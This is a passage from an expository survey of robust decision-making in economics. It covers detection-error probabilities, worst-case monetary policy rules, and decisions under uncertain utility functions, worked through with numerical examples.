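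A shock matters much more to the investor in the random-walk model than in the trend-stationary one. The discounted sum of its effects on log consumption is σ/(1 − β), or 1.0, in the random-walk model and σ/(1 − 0.98β), or 0.2, in the trend-stationary model. With the same θ, an opponent therefore shifts the mean five times as far in the random-walk model. When θ is 4.1, p is 0.03 and the price of risk is 0.25 in the random-walk model, compared with 0.35 and 0.05 in the trend-stationary model.

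Holding p fixed removes this difference. The values of γ below come from QuantEcon's formulas for each p, and γ can be read as a relabelled θ.

| p | γ, random walk | γ, trend-stationary | Price of risk in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 23 | 110 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 168 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 215 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 50 | 245 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 303 | 0.32 |

The two models also give similar interest rates. At a p of 0.10, the rate is 0.92 per cent a quarter in the random-walk model and 0.84 per cent in the other.

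QuantEcon calls the agreement striking and counts it in favour of reading γ as doubt, but the formulas make it less surprising. For a given length of record, p depends only on the shift w, and the price of risk depends on w and σ, which is very small. Any two models with normal shocks and a constant worst-case shift will therefore have nearly the same price of risk at the same p. Someone who reads γ as risk aversion could also reply that at most one of the two consumption models is right, so there is no need to explain why the two models require different levels of risk aversion.

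The result is more useful as a rule for calibration. An economist who moves from one model to another has to recalculate θ but can keep p. The same applies when an estimate changes within one model. In the trend-stationary model, the estimated persistence is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.01. With γ held at 250, p is about 0.03 if the true value is 0.98, 0.09 if it is 0.97, and 0.0007 if it is 0.99.

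### A disputed number

In the text of QuantEcon's lecture, the trend-stationary model needs a γ of about 75, but the table its code prints implies more than 200. The lower figure comes from the original article, by Barillas and colleagues. Okubo contrasts it with the figure of about 250 that Hansen and Sargent gave in their book *Robustness* (2008) for almost the same data. He found 75 difficult to corroborate and used 250, for which he calculated a p of 0.028.

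The formulas support the higher figure. In the trend-stationary model, a γ of 75 produces a price of risk of 0.08, less than a third of the observed price. Tallarini, using a slightly different estimate of consumption, needed a γ between 106 and 250 to produce a price of 0.25, depending on the interest rate he wanted to match. The correction strengthens the case for p, because the values of γ that the two models require differ by a factor of five rather than by half.

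### Whether a p of 0.03 is a reasonable fear

Both models match the observed price of risk only when p is about 0.03, well below the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that economists usually treat as moderate. At that p, the worst-case growth rate is 3.8 standard errors below the estimate. The data are about 1,200 times as probable under the estimated growth rate as under the worst case, so an investor who guarded against the worst case would be ignoring a good deal of evidence.

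QuantEcon argues that the investor's fears are reasonable because average growth is very hard to estimate. It describes the worst-case growth rate as inside or very near a band of two standard errors around the estimate when p is between 0.05 and 0.20. That description is generous at a p of 0.05, where the worst case is 3.3 standard errors from the estimate.

With a p of 0.10, doubt produces a price of risk of 0.17, about two thirds of the observed figure. With a p of 0.20, it produces a little under half of it. This agrees with what Anderson and colleagues concluded about the saver, that doubts which are hard to detect explain much of the premium but not all of it. Barillas and colleagues also say only, in their abstract, that plausible values of p give prices that "approach" the required level.

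But the required level is uncertain. The premium has a standard deviation of 7.67 points, so its average over 235 quarters has a standard error of 0.50 points if returns are independent from quarter to quarter. The ratio of 0.254 then has a standard error of about 0.07. A p of 0.10 gives a ratio of 0.17, only 1.2 standard errors lower. Moderate doubt may therefore be enough to explain the premium investors expected, if they were also somewhat lucky in the returns they received.

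### What the premium says about the cost of recessions

The choice between the readings matters for policy because stabilising the economy is extremely valuable if the premium reflects risk aversion. Lucas estimated that people would give up about 0.05 per cent of their consumption to remove all fluctuations around its average path. Tallarini's investors, who are highly risk-averse, would give up 10 per cent or more in the random-walk model at a price of risk of 0.25.

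If the premium reflects doubt, most of that value would come from knowing the right model of growth, and stabilisation policy doesn't provide that knowledge. For the random walk at a p of 0.10, QuantEcon calculates that removing the fluctuations alone is worth 0.25 per cent of consumption, and removing the doubt is worth another 8.7 per cent.

A fixed p does not standardise this second cost as well as it standardises prices. Barillas and colleagues report nearly identical costs of doubt for the two models, but QuantEcon's formula for the trend-stationary model gives 1.7 per cent at the same p, a fifth of the random-walk figure. The gap again arises because shocks last longer in the random-walk model. At a p of 0.03, the worst case lowers consumption after 60 years by about 25 per cent in the random-walk model and 6 per cent in the trend-stationary model, although the two distortions are equally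 hard to detect in the data.

### Estimating θ from behaviour

An economist could also estimate θ by finding the value that best explains what people do, instead of choosing p. As with the saver, quantities such as output and consumption are of little use for this. When Tallarini raised γ from 1 to 100 in a model with production and investment, the standard deviation of consumption growth fell only from 0.546 to 0.541 per cent. By contrast, matching the equity premium in the random-walk model gives an estimate of about 4.1 for θ.

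Such an estimate depends on knowing investors' baseline. Suppose prices look as if investors expect growth of 1.5 per cent a year. They may have a baseline of 2.0 per cent and distrust it, or they may have a baseline of 1.5 per cent and trust it. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, proves more generally that data cannot identify the baseline and the preference parameters together, even if the economist knows the worst-case model completely. If the economist fixes the baseline, the data do identify the worst-case model and, at least locally, the preference parameters.

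In his application, the baseline is a mixture of several forecasting models, which he likens to a panel of experts whose weights change with the state of the economy. The estimated distortion is volatile and larger in bad times, when the worst-case model makes very low consumption growth much more likely. In the models of Barillas and colleagues, by contrast, the distortion is the same every quarter.

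Estimating θ from prices measures how cautious investors are, whether or not their caution is sensible, so a central bank can't use the estimate to decide how cautious to be. An economist who has estimated θ also still needs p, which is 0.03 in the random-walk model, to judge whether the implied fears are credible.

### A worst case that some economists already believe

In Barillas and colleagues' model, investors fear a lower average growth rate. Bidder and Dew-Becker (2014), in *Long-Run Risk is the Worst-Case Scenario*, study an investor who knows the average but not how growth changes over time. The investor estimates these dynamics with very few restrictions and incurs a penalty for considering models far from the estimate. Bidder and Dew-Becker measure this distance with a statistic that compares the size of fluctuations at each frequency, from short cycles to very long ones.

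Even if consumption growth is pure noise, the worst-case model adds a small component that persists for decades. This resembles the "long-run risk", or slow swings in the growth rate, that Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 to explain the equity premium. Critics objected that nobody could test for such swings. Bidder and Dew-Becker argue that a cautious investor should worry about such a model because it is both very harmful and very hard to reject. It is harmful because the investor most dislikes the slowest fluctuations, and hard to reject because a distortion confined to a narrow band of low frequencies leaves little trace in the data.

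Their investor needs a γ of only 4.8, which in the earlier gamble means giving up 2.3 per cent of wealth. In a 100-year sample, a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the worst-case model less than 7 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if it were true. The likelihood-ratio test behind p is a different test and might do better, but fearing this model looks much easier to defend than fearing one with a p of 0.03. The worst case is more extreme than Bansal and Yaron's model, as its swings have a half-life of 70 years instead of 3. Their own model reproduces the ratio of share prices to dividends well from 1882 to the early 1990s, but not over the following two decades.

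The result depends on letting the investor consider a wide range of models. If the investor is sure that growth depends only on its last two values, the worst case is substantially different, because such a model can't produce very slow swings in growth without also changing faster ones. Restricting a set to one family of models can therefore exclude the most damaging model that the data allow, however large the set's radius.

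*Fragile Beliefs and the Price of Uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) gives the investor two specific models, one with long-run risk and one without, and a fear that both are wrong. The resulting pessimism makes premia rise in bad times. *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) replaces the pair with a family of models that differ in the size and persistence of growth, and again finds premia that vary over time.

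## Interest-rate rules: when worst-case policy is too strong

Asset prices show how cautious investors are, but a central bank has to decide how cautious it ought to be. Central banks influence the economy mainly through a short-term interest rate, and economists often describe their policy with a rule of the form

interest rate = g₁ × inflation + g₂ × output gap

where every quantity is a deviation from its normal level. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can produce without pushing inflation up. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule, now named after him, with a g₁ of 1.5 and a g₂ of 0.5. A bank that distrusts its model can choose these coefficients much as the distrustful saver chose a consumption plan. It works out the worst nearby model for each rule and picks the rule that does best in its own worst case.

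### Why doubt can strengthen the response

One might expect a doubtful bank to do less. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, explains why it may do more, using a model with one equation:

next inflation = a × current inflation + b × output gap + shock

The bank in this model controls the output gap directly and sets it to −f times inflation, so f measures the strength of its response. A fraction a − bf of any inflation then carries over to the next period. If the bank cares equally about the variances of inflation and the output gap, its loss is proportional to

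(1 + f²) / (1 − (a − bf)²)

A stronger response makes output fluctuate more, which raises the numerator, but it also makes inflation die out sooner, which raises the denominator. Suppose the bank's best estimates are a = 0.8 and b = 0.5.

| What the bank doubts | Range it considers | Best response f |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.50 |
| The persistence of inflation | a from 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.78 |
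| The effect of output on inflation | b from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.43 |

A bank that doubts its estimate of persistence prepares for an a of 1.0, at which inflation never fades by itself. It therefore responds more strongly, which reduces the loss by 11 per cent if that worst case is true and increases it by 8 per cent if the baseline is true. A bank that doubts the effect of output prepares for a b of 0.3, at which each point of lost output reduces inflation less, so it responds slightly less. Svensson states that a weaker effect calls for a stronger response, but his loss formula implies this only when the bank puts little weight on output. A bank that cared only about inflation would choose an f of 1.6 in all three cases.

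According to Barlevy's *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), the early applications of worst-case reasoning to monetary policy all led to recommendations for stronger responses. This seemed to contradict William Brainard's 1967 result that a policymaker should do less when unsure how powerful a policy is. Brainard assumed that the policymaker knows the probability distribution of the policy's effect. Barlevy dropped that assumption, applied worst-case reasoning to the same problem, and found that it can also lead to caution. Under this reasoning, a policymaker who does not know whether the policy will raise or lower the target variable should not react to news at all.

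In larger models, the stronger response usually comes from a fear of slow-moving errors. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, studied Laurence Ball's small open-economy model. Under the ordinary rule, slow movements contribute most to the variance of inflation and output. The bank's imagined opponent therefore makes the shocks persistent, although Ball's model treats them as independent, and the bank adjusts interest rates more aggressively in response. With 147 observations, one of the worst-case models they considered has a detection-error probability p of 0.25, so they think it is reasonable to fear that model.

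### A bank that believed in a false trade-off

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, tested three ways of allowing for doubt in an economy where they knew what the central bank was getting wrong. They took the economy from Sargent's 1999 explanation of US inflation in the 1970s. In it, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, and people soon come to expect whatever inflation the bank aims for. The bank doesn't know this. Each quarter it fits the equation

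unemployment = c₀ + c₁ × inflation

to past data, giving old observations less weight, and treats c₁ as a trade-off it can exploit.

When c₁ is negative, the bank aims for some inflation to reduce unemployment. Inflation drifts towards 5 per cent, while unemployment stays at about 5 per cent on average. Eventually a run of chance shocks makes the trade-off seem to disappear, and the bank brings inflation down to about zero. Further shocks then lead the bank to believe in the trade-off again, and the cycle repeats.

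The three rules differ in what the bank thinks might be wrong:

- **Bayesian.** The bank treats the estimates of c₀ and c₁ as uncertain, with a known mean and variance, and minimises its average loss.
- **Structured.** The bank thinks that the equation has the right form but that each coefficient could lie anywhere within a certain number of standard errors of its average past estimate. It prepares for the worst combination.
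- **Unstructured.** The bank thinks that the equation could be wrong in any way. An opponent can add any amount to unemployment but pays a penalty μ, which plays the same role as θ, on the square of that amount.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen ran each rule for 4,000 quarters with the same shocks and measured the average loss from unemployment and inflation. They scaled the losses so that the ordinary rule's loss equals 1.

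| Rule | Setting | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No allowance for doubt | 1.00 |
| Bayesian | Estimated standard errors | 1.07 |
| Bayesian | Standard errors multiplied by 5 | 1.26 |
| Structured | Within 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Structured | Within 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Structured | Within 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
| Structured | Within 3 standard errors | 0.97 |
| Unstructured | μ = 2 | 1.22 |
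| Unstructured | μ = 1.1 | 1.64 |
| Unstructured | μ = 1.01 | 2.52 |

For comparison, the loss would be 0.77 for a bank that could commit to zero inflation and 1.54 under permanent inflation of 5 per cent. Only the structured rule improved on ignoring the problem, and only when its range was wide enough. The unstructured rule produced a larger loss than permanent 5 per cent inflation when μ was 1.1 or below.

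The formulas for the bank's inflation target show why:

ordinary target = −c₀c₁ / (1 + c₁²)

unstructured target = −c₀c₁ / (1 + c₁² − 1/μ)

Suppose the bank expects unemployment of 5 per cent without inflation and thinks that each point of inflation lowers it by 0.1 points. The ordinary inflation target is then 0.5 per cent. The unstructured target is 5 per cent with a μ of 1.1 and 25 per cent with a μ of 1.01. The opponent threatens to raise unemployment, and the bank responds with inflation, the only tool it thinks it has. It never doubts the slope c₁, which is the part of the model that is wrong, so the more it doubts its model, the more inflation it creates to exploit a trade-off that does not exist.

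Under the structured rule, the opponent can change the slope. Whenever inflation has been positive, the worst slope is the one at which inflation does least to reduce unemployment. A bank that prepares for this slope sees little reason to create inflation. When the range of slopes is two standard errors wide, inflation averages zero, although it fluctuates a good deal. With a range of 0.2 standard errors, the bank still trusts the trade-off too much and inflation rises gradually. Results improve sharply at 0.25, but they come from a single sequence of shocks, so the exact threshold may not mean much.

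Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that policymakers need some idea of where their model is wrong. They knew the error was in the slope because they had put it there, but a central bank in 1970 would have had to suspect that on its own.

### The shape of the set

The size of a set is how far its models may lie from the baseline. Its shape is how far it extends in each direction, which determines the kinds of error the bank prepares for. Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, found that enlarging a set of the wrong shape does not make it safe. They used Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson's two-equation model of the US economy. They first treated uncertainty as unstructured, meaning extra shocks of limited total size. As they raised the limit towards infinity, the robust rule approached a response of 3.10 to inflation and 1.41 to the output gap.

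A modest error in the model's coefficients was enough to make the economy unstable under this rule, which should have been safe against almost anything. The error lay within a 20 per cent confidence region around the estimates, so the data gave little reason to reject it. A version of the Taylor rule kept the economy stable for every error within a 60 per cent region.

The dangerous error concerned the effect of interest rates on output. In the estimated model, a one-point rise in the real interest rate lowers the output gap by 0.32 points in the next quarter, and a delayed effect then raises it by 0.24 points. In the altered model, the two effects are 0.51 and 0.41 points. An aggressive rule makes such an error matter more because the bank moves interest rates more. The unstructured description leaves out this connection because the limit on the opponent's shocks stays the same however the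 bank behaves.

Onatski and Williams then estimated the set from data. They modelled the baseline's past errors as coming from three sources: wrong coefficients or missing lags, shocks that persist, and early economic statistics that agencies later revise. For each source, they set the range of errors to contain half of the simulated draws from their estimates. At first, every simple rule they tried left at least one model in the set unstable. They therefore added a prior belief about coefficients and lags under which the Taylor rule would keep the economy stable about 90 per cent of the time.

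| Errors in the set | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| Coefficients and lags | 1.69 | 1.20 | 35.9 |
| Persistent shocks | 2.09 | 1.35 | 45.2 |
| Revised statistics | 2.32 | 1.02 | 41.5 |
| All three | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |
| All three, business-cycle errors only | 1.50 | 0.50 | 27.9 |

With all three sources, the robust rule is almost the same as the ordinary one. In the last row, Onatski and Williams kept only errors that produce cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, and the robust rule became exactly the Taylor rule. Until then, the slowest errors had largely determined the worst case. In this model an output gap pushes inflation up for as long as it lasts, so the bank must respond strongly to stop inflation from drifting.

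They defend leaving out slow errors by arguing that the model describes short-run fluctuations and implies little about the long run. This is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about the model rather than on evidence from the data. Slow errors are also the hardest to detect, which is why Bidder and Dew-Becker's investor feared them most. A set sized only by detectability would therefore include them.

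Onatski and Williams acknowledge that their estimated set also has a flaw. They set the range for each kind of error separately and ignored correlations between the errors, so the worst-case model could combine errors that rarely occur together. That model fell far outside the band that contained half of the models in their Bayesian analysis.

### A limit of 0.2 on detection errors

In *Methods for Robust Control*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006) chose the size of the set by setting θ so that p would be 0.2 with 200 periods of data. Their example economy has forward-looking households and firms, and shocks to technology, consumers' preferences and firms' price markups.

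They did this for two versions of the central bank's problem. In the first, the bank sees the current shocks before it acts, and the opponent can change only their averages. In the second, the bank decides how to respond before it sees the shocks, and the opponent can also change their variances and correlations. The table shows what happens in each version if the baseline is correct.

| Policy | θ | Variance of interest rate | Variance of inflation | Loss |
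|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Infinite | 13.6 | 0.77 | 1.44 |
| Robust, averages distorted | 33.3 | 23.2 | 1.02 | 2.15 |
| Robust, averages and variances distorted | 20.9 | 15.2 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

In both versions the bank mainly fears that inflation is more persistent than the baseline implies, and moves interest rates more in response to shocks. Dennis (2006) also found that a robust central bank should worry mostly about errors on the supply side of its model.

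Although p is 0.2 in both versions, robustness raises the bank's loss by 49 per cent in the first and about 2 per cent in the second. Dennis and colleagues trace most of this difference to expected future preference shocks, which the bank cannot easily offset. When they removed those expectations from the model, robustness raised the loss more in the second version than in the first. They do not report how the ordinary policy would perform in the worst case, so it is unclear how much protection the bank gets in return for the 49 per cent increase.

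### Hidden beliefs and the edge of the set

Christopher Sims warned in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that a mechanical procedure can commit policymakers to beliefs they would firmly reject if someone spelled them out. A worst-case rule is often the best rule for someone who holds particular beliefs, so an economist can work backwards from the rule to those beliefs. If those beliefs make no sense, Sims recommends discarding the rule.

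Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, carried out this exercise for four models that the European Central Bank used for policy analysis. The worst-case rule across the four reduced average performance only moderately. But the beliefs that would justify the rule put most of their weight on a single model, so a bank that took all four seriously might not want to act on those beliefs.

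Sims also complained that work on robust rules at the time covered minor uncertainties carefully and left out major ones. The studies he reviewed looked at small errors in the coefficients of linear models. None of them allowed for interest rates falling to zero and leaving the central bank unable to stop deflation. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in 2008. A central bank that had read those studies might have felt protected against errors in its model when it was not protected against this risk.

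Svensson's objection is about the edge of the set. In his one-equation example, the worst model always lies there, so the choice of edge largely determines the policy. If the bank is unsure how persistent inflation is, its response f is 0.62 when the range for the persistence parameter a ends at 0.9 and 0.78 when it ends at 1.0. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.6 to 0.4 does not change f. Svensson adds that the models at the edge would determine the policy even if someone willing to assign probabilities considered them extremely unlikely.

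Barlevy replies that people use worst-case rules because they cannot assign such probabilities, and so cannot call the worst case unlikely. He also notes that a policy designed for the worst model often does well in similar models. However, he accepts that the set is somewhat arbitrary. He compares the bank with a hiker lost in a forest who knows that a straight road lies exactly one mile away but not in which direction. The known distance determines the hiker's set of possibilities, and a well-chosen path is guaranteed to reach the road within about 6.4 miles. A central bank has no comparable fact from which to work out how wrong its model could be.

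### How far detectability answers the objections

Hansen and Sargent do not reply to Sims or Svensson by name in their 2001 paper, but their method offers an answer. To choose θ by detectability, the bank must calculate the worst-case model, so it can see which beliefs its rule guards against. This approach also uses evidence to set the boundary of the set of models.

In the false trade-off example, the unstructured rule with a μ of 1.1 aimed for 5 per cent inflation, and its worst-case model added 45 percentage points to unemployment. The economy's shocks have standard deviations of only 0.3 points, so a single observation would rule that model out. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen did not calibrate μ by detectability. If they had, using 200 observations and a p of 0.10, the opponent could have added less than 0.1 points, and the inflation target would have risen by about a hundredth of a point.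 This would have removed the overcorrection but also almost all of the effect of robustness, so the bank would have gone on exploiting the false trade-off much as before.

Svensson's objection becomes weaker but still applies. Suppose the bank estimates the persistence of inflation at 0.8 with a standard error of 0.08. An error rate p of 0.20 puts the edge of the set at roughly 0.93, and the bank's response is 0.67. A p of 0.10 puts the edge at roughly 1.0, and the response is 0.79. The bank can justify either edge by its error rate, which is much better than choosing one by intuition. But it still has to choose the error rate, and the worst model still lies at the edge.

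The reply helps least with choosing the shape of the set. In Dennis and colleagues' economy, two sets with the same p led to costs of 2 and 49 per cent. Detectability also does not account for a danger that the economist has left out of the model, such as an interest rate stuck at zero. Inspecting the worst case helps with such a danger only if someone notices that it is missing.

Some mistakes also cannot be detected from the data. Hansen and Sargent describe governments whose wrong model fits the data as well as the true model does, however long the record, because the two disagree only about policies the government has not tried. Sargent's central bank is in this position when inflation settles near 5 per cent. Its equation predicts unemployment correctly at that rate and is wrong only about what would happen if the bank aimed for zero inflation. Hansen and Sargent note that critics of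 such a government can show its model is wrong only by arguing from theory or waiting for unusual events.

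## Sets of utility functions in economics

The savers and central banks discussed so far may have the wrong model, but they know their objectives. Uhlig asked whether policy makers should also guard against errors in the objective. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the decision maker knows the probabilities but is unsure of the utility function.

### Preferences with gaps

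The standard theory of choice between lotteries assumes that a person can rank any two of them, a property called completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped this assumption and kept the other axioms. They proved that a set of utility functions then represents the person's preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. When the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the person cannot rank the two.

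Suppose a trustee must choose between $36 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing, on behalf of a beneficiary whose attitude to risk the trustee doesn't know. The trustee considers two utility functions for an amount of money x: u₁ = x, under which the beneficiary doesn't mind risk, and u₂ = 5√x, under which the beneficiary dislikes it. The gamble has an expected utility of 50 under u₁ and 25 under u₂, while the $36 has a utility of 36 and 30, so the trustee can't rank the two options. Under both functions, the gamble is better than any sure sum below $25 and worse than any above $50, but the trustee can't rank it against sums in between.

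Bewley's theory works the same way with many probability distributions and one utility function. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls Bewley's case indecisiveness in beliefs and the trustee's case indecisiveness in tastes.

The gaps in a person's ranking determine the size of the set. Someone who can rank more pairs of options has a smaller set, and someone who can rank every pair has only one utility function. Like the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, this set summarises preferences, not how much doubt the evidence justifies.

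### A choice that depends on the units

The trustee still has to choose, and could rate each option by its lowest expected utility, as the maxmin rule does for a set of probabilities. The table shows the result with the original u₂ and with u₂ doubled to 10√x.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Lowest | u₂ doubled | Lowest after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
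| $36 for sure | 36 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 36 |

The trustee takes the $36 with the original function and the gamble with the doubled one. But people with utilities 5√x and 10√x make the same choice between any two lotteries, so the trustee cannot learn from the beneficiary's choices which version to use. Adding 20 to u₂ causes the same reversal.

This problem doesn't arise when only the probabilities vary, because every rating then uses the same utility function, and the probabilities can't be rescaled since they must add up to 1. Dubra and colleagues' rule also avoids the problem by comparing options under one function at a time.

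### Cautious expected utility

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, convert utility into money before they take the minimum. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person would consider equally good. Their rule is

rating of a lottery = the lowest certainty equivalent over all utility functions in the set

The gamble has a certainty equivalent of $50 under u₁ and $25 under u₂, and doubling either function does not change these figures. The $36 is worth $36 under both. The trustee therefore values the gamble at $25 and takes the $36, whatever units utility is measured in.

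Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed the rule to explain why people are especially attracted to sure things. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of 95 participants chose 3,000 for sure over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. More than half of the participants chose the sure 3,000 and also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. No single utility function allows both choices, because the second pair of options is the first pair with each chance of winning divided by four.

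Two utility functions are enough to explain the pattern. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, which give the following certainty equivalents:

| Option | First function | Second function | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 per cent chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25 per cent chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20 per cent chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

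The first function gives the lowest rating for the 80 per cent chance, and the second gives the lowest rating for the two smaller chances. Caution lowers the rating of every gamble but never the rating of a sure sum.

The cautious rule can also complete an incomplete ranking. Suppose a person has the incomplete preferences that Dubra and colleagues describe, and takes the sure sum whenever they can't rank it against a lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that only one complete ranking fits this policy, the one given by applying the cautious rule to the original set of utility functions. Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues had derived the maxmin rule from Bewley's theory in a similar way in 2010.

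Choices reveal only part of the set, because a function never affects the rating if the set already contains a more risk-averse one. The trustee's u₁ is therefore redundant, so the trustee behaves exactly like someone certain of u₂. After removing redundant functions, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtain a smallest set that is unique apart from averages of its members. One person's smallest set contains another's exactly when the first person is more indecisive.

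An economist can approximate the set from a limited number of observations. If a person values a lottery at $30, any function that gives it a lower value can't be in the set. The estimate starts too large and shrinks as observations exclude more functions. It shrinks towards the person's own set, which may contain many functions, whereas the set under the detection-error rule shrinks towards a single model as the record grows.

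### Fixing two reference outcomes

The reversal can also be prevented by choosing two outcomes and giving each the same utility under every function. Multiplying a function by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve all choices between lotteries, so fixing two utilities determines the function's scale and zero point. If the trustee sets the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of $100 to 100, u₁ is x and u₂ is 10√x. The lowest rating is then 50 for the gamble and 36 for the $36, so the trustee takes the gamble.

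Certainty equivalents led to the opposite choice. Between the two reference outcomes, 10√x is always greater than x, so the function with no risk aversion always gives the lowest expected utility, whereas the most risk-averse function always gives the lowest certainty equivalent. A cautious trustee can therefore end up acting on either the least or the most risk-averse function in the same set, depending on how the trustee makes the functions comparable.

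The choice of reference outcomes also matters. If the trustee assigns a utility of 100 to $25 instead of to $100, the lowest rating is 100 for the gamble and 120 for the $36, so the trustee takes the $36. The trustee's decision changes when the upper reference outcome is about $52.

Fixing the utilities of two outcomes assumes that the difference between them matters equally under every function. This is a substantive judgement about the beneficiary, and choices between lotteries cannot test it. Certainty equivalents require something, usually money, that is always better to have more of under every function. That is reasonable for an investor but not for the farmer whose absent owner might care only about the soil, because no sum of money would then be equivalent to a crop.

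Maccheroni's 2002 theory, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast with their own, takes the minimum of expected utility itself. One of his axioms concerns mixtures with the best possible outcome, and it holds if every function gives that outcome the same value. In a theory of this kind, the relative scales of the functions help describe a person, so doubling one function generally describes someone who makes different choices. This works for an economist who can observe those choices, but a trustee who has to build the set before choosing has no choices to observe.

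### Utility functions that fit a person's answers

Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, study a person with a single utility function that the analyst doesn't know. The analyst's set contains every utility function that agrees with the comparisons the person has made and with general conditions on its shape. Risk aversion, for example, requires a concave function, under which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Other conditions include prudence, which makes people save more when their future income is riskier, and an S shape, with risk-seeking over losses and risk aversion over gains. The analyst looks for the decision with the best worst case across this set, and Armbruster and Delage show how to solve the problem with either expected utilities or certainty equivalents. This approach is now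 called preference-robust optimisation.

The trustee could build such a set by questioning the beneficiary. If the trustee sets the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 100, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 under every function, and only the utility of $36 is uncertain.

| What the trustee knows | Possible utility of $36 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| More money is better | 0 to 100 | Gamble |
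| The beneficiary is also risk-averse | 36 to 100 | Gamble |
| The beneficiary also prefers $30 for sure to the gamble | 54 to 100 | $36 |

The last row follows from concavity. A concave function that is at least 50 at $30 and equals 100 at $100 can't fall below the straight line between those points, which has a height of 54 at $36. A trustee who used certainty equivalents would take the $36 in all three rows, so the two methods agree after one useful answer.

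The size of this set depends on the questions the analyst asks and the shape the analyst assumes. This approach has no counterpart to the detection-error probability p, because the analyst treats every answer as certainly true.

Later work tries to shrink the set with few questions. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe a utility function by how much it rises between successive amounts of money. The set of possible functions is then a polyhedron, and each answer removes part of it. Their method uses the polyhedron's centre and longest axis to design the next question. They assume no particular shape for the utility function, since a wrong assumption could exclude the true one.

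Zhang, Guo and colleagues also worry that a large set makes decisions too conservative. They treat the centre of the solid as a best estimate and let the analyst adjust the weight given to departures from it. This resembles Gajdos and colleagues' method of shrinking a set of probabilities towards its centre. The adjustment makes the decision less cautious, but its size reflects attitude rather than evidence.

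An analyst can also be wrong about how a person's answers relate to their preferences. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) simulated a person who follows cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. After 50 questions of each main type, their method correctly predicted about 98 per cent of new choices. They then simulated an analyst who questioned the same kind of person but assumed no distortion of probabilities. From 40 answers onwards, the true function lay outside the analyst's set, and further questions made the set smaller without bringing the function back. The person had answered every question truthfully, so the error came entirely from the wrong assumption.

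### Contradictory answers

People also contradict themselves. Suppose the beneficiary prefers $30 to the gamble on Monday and prefers the gamble to $35 on Tuesday. No utility function that increases with money fits both preferences, so the set is empty and the trustee has no worst case to calculate.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) offers two ways to keep the set from being empty. In one, the analyst lets each comparison be off by some amount of utility and limits the total error to Γ. If the beneficiary is risk-averse, the trustee needs a Γ of at least 3.6 on the scale from 0 to 100 for any function to fit both answers. Γ is in units of utility, so its meaning depends on the reference outcomes.

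The analyst can instead limit the number of wrong answers, which doesn't involve units. An analyst who knew how often people answer wrongly could set this limit statistically. For example, if each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, allowing up to 9 wrong answers in 50 would keep the true function in the set about 97.5 per cent of the time. But the error rate is hard to find out. Zhang, Guo and colleagues review work by marketing researchers who have also allowed for errors in their methods for choosing questions, in one case with Bayesian learning about the consumer's tastes.

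Some contradictions may reflect changing tastes rather than mistakes. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) supposes that a person's utility function varies at random from one occasion to the next. In the paper's example, Hannah chooses between two jackets. Jacket A is worth 0.9 under one of her utility functions and 0.4 under the other, while jacket B is worth 0.5 under both. If nothing is known about how often she has each taste, A's worst-case average is 0.4, so she should buy B. If her past purchases show that the first function applies at least half the time, A's worst-case average is 0.65, so she should buy A.

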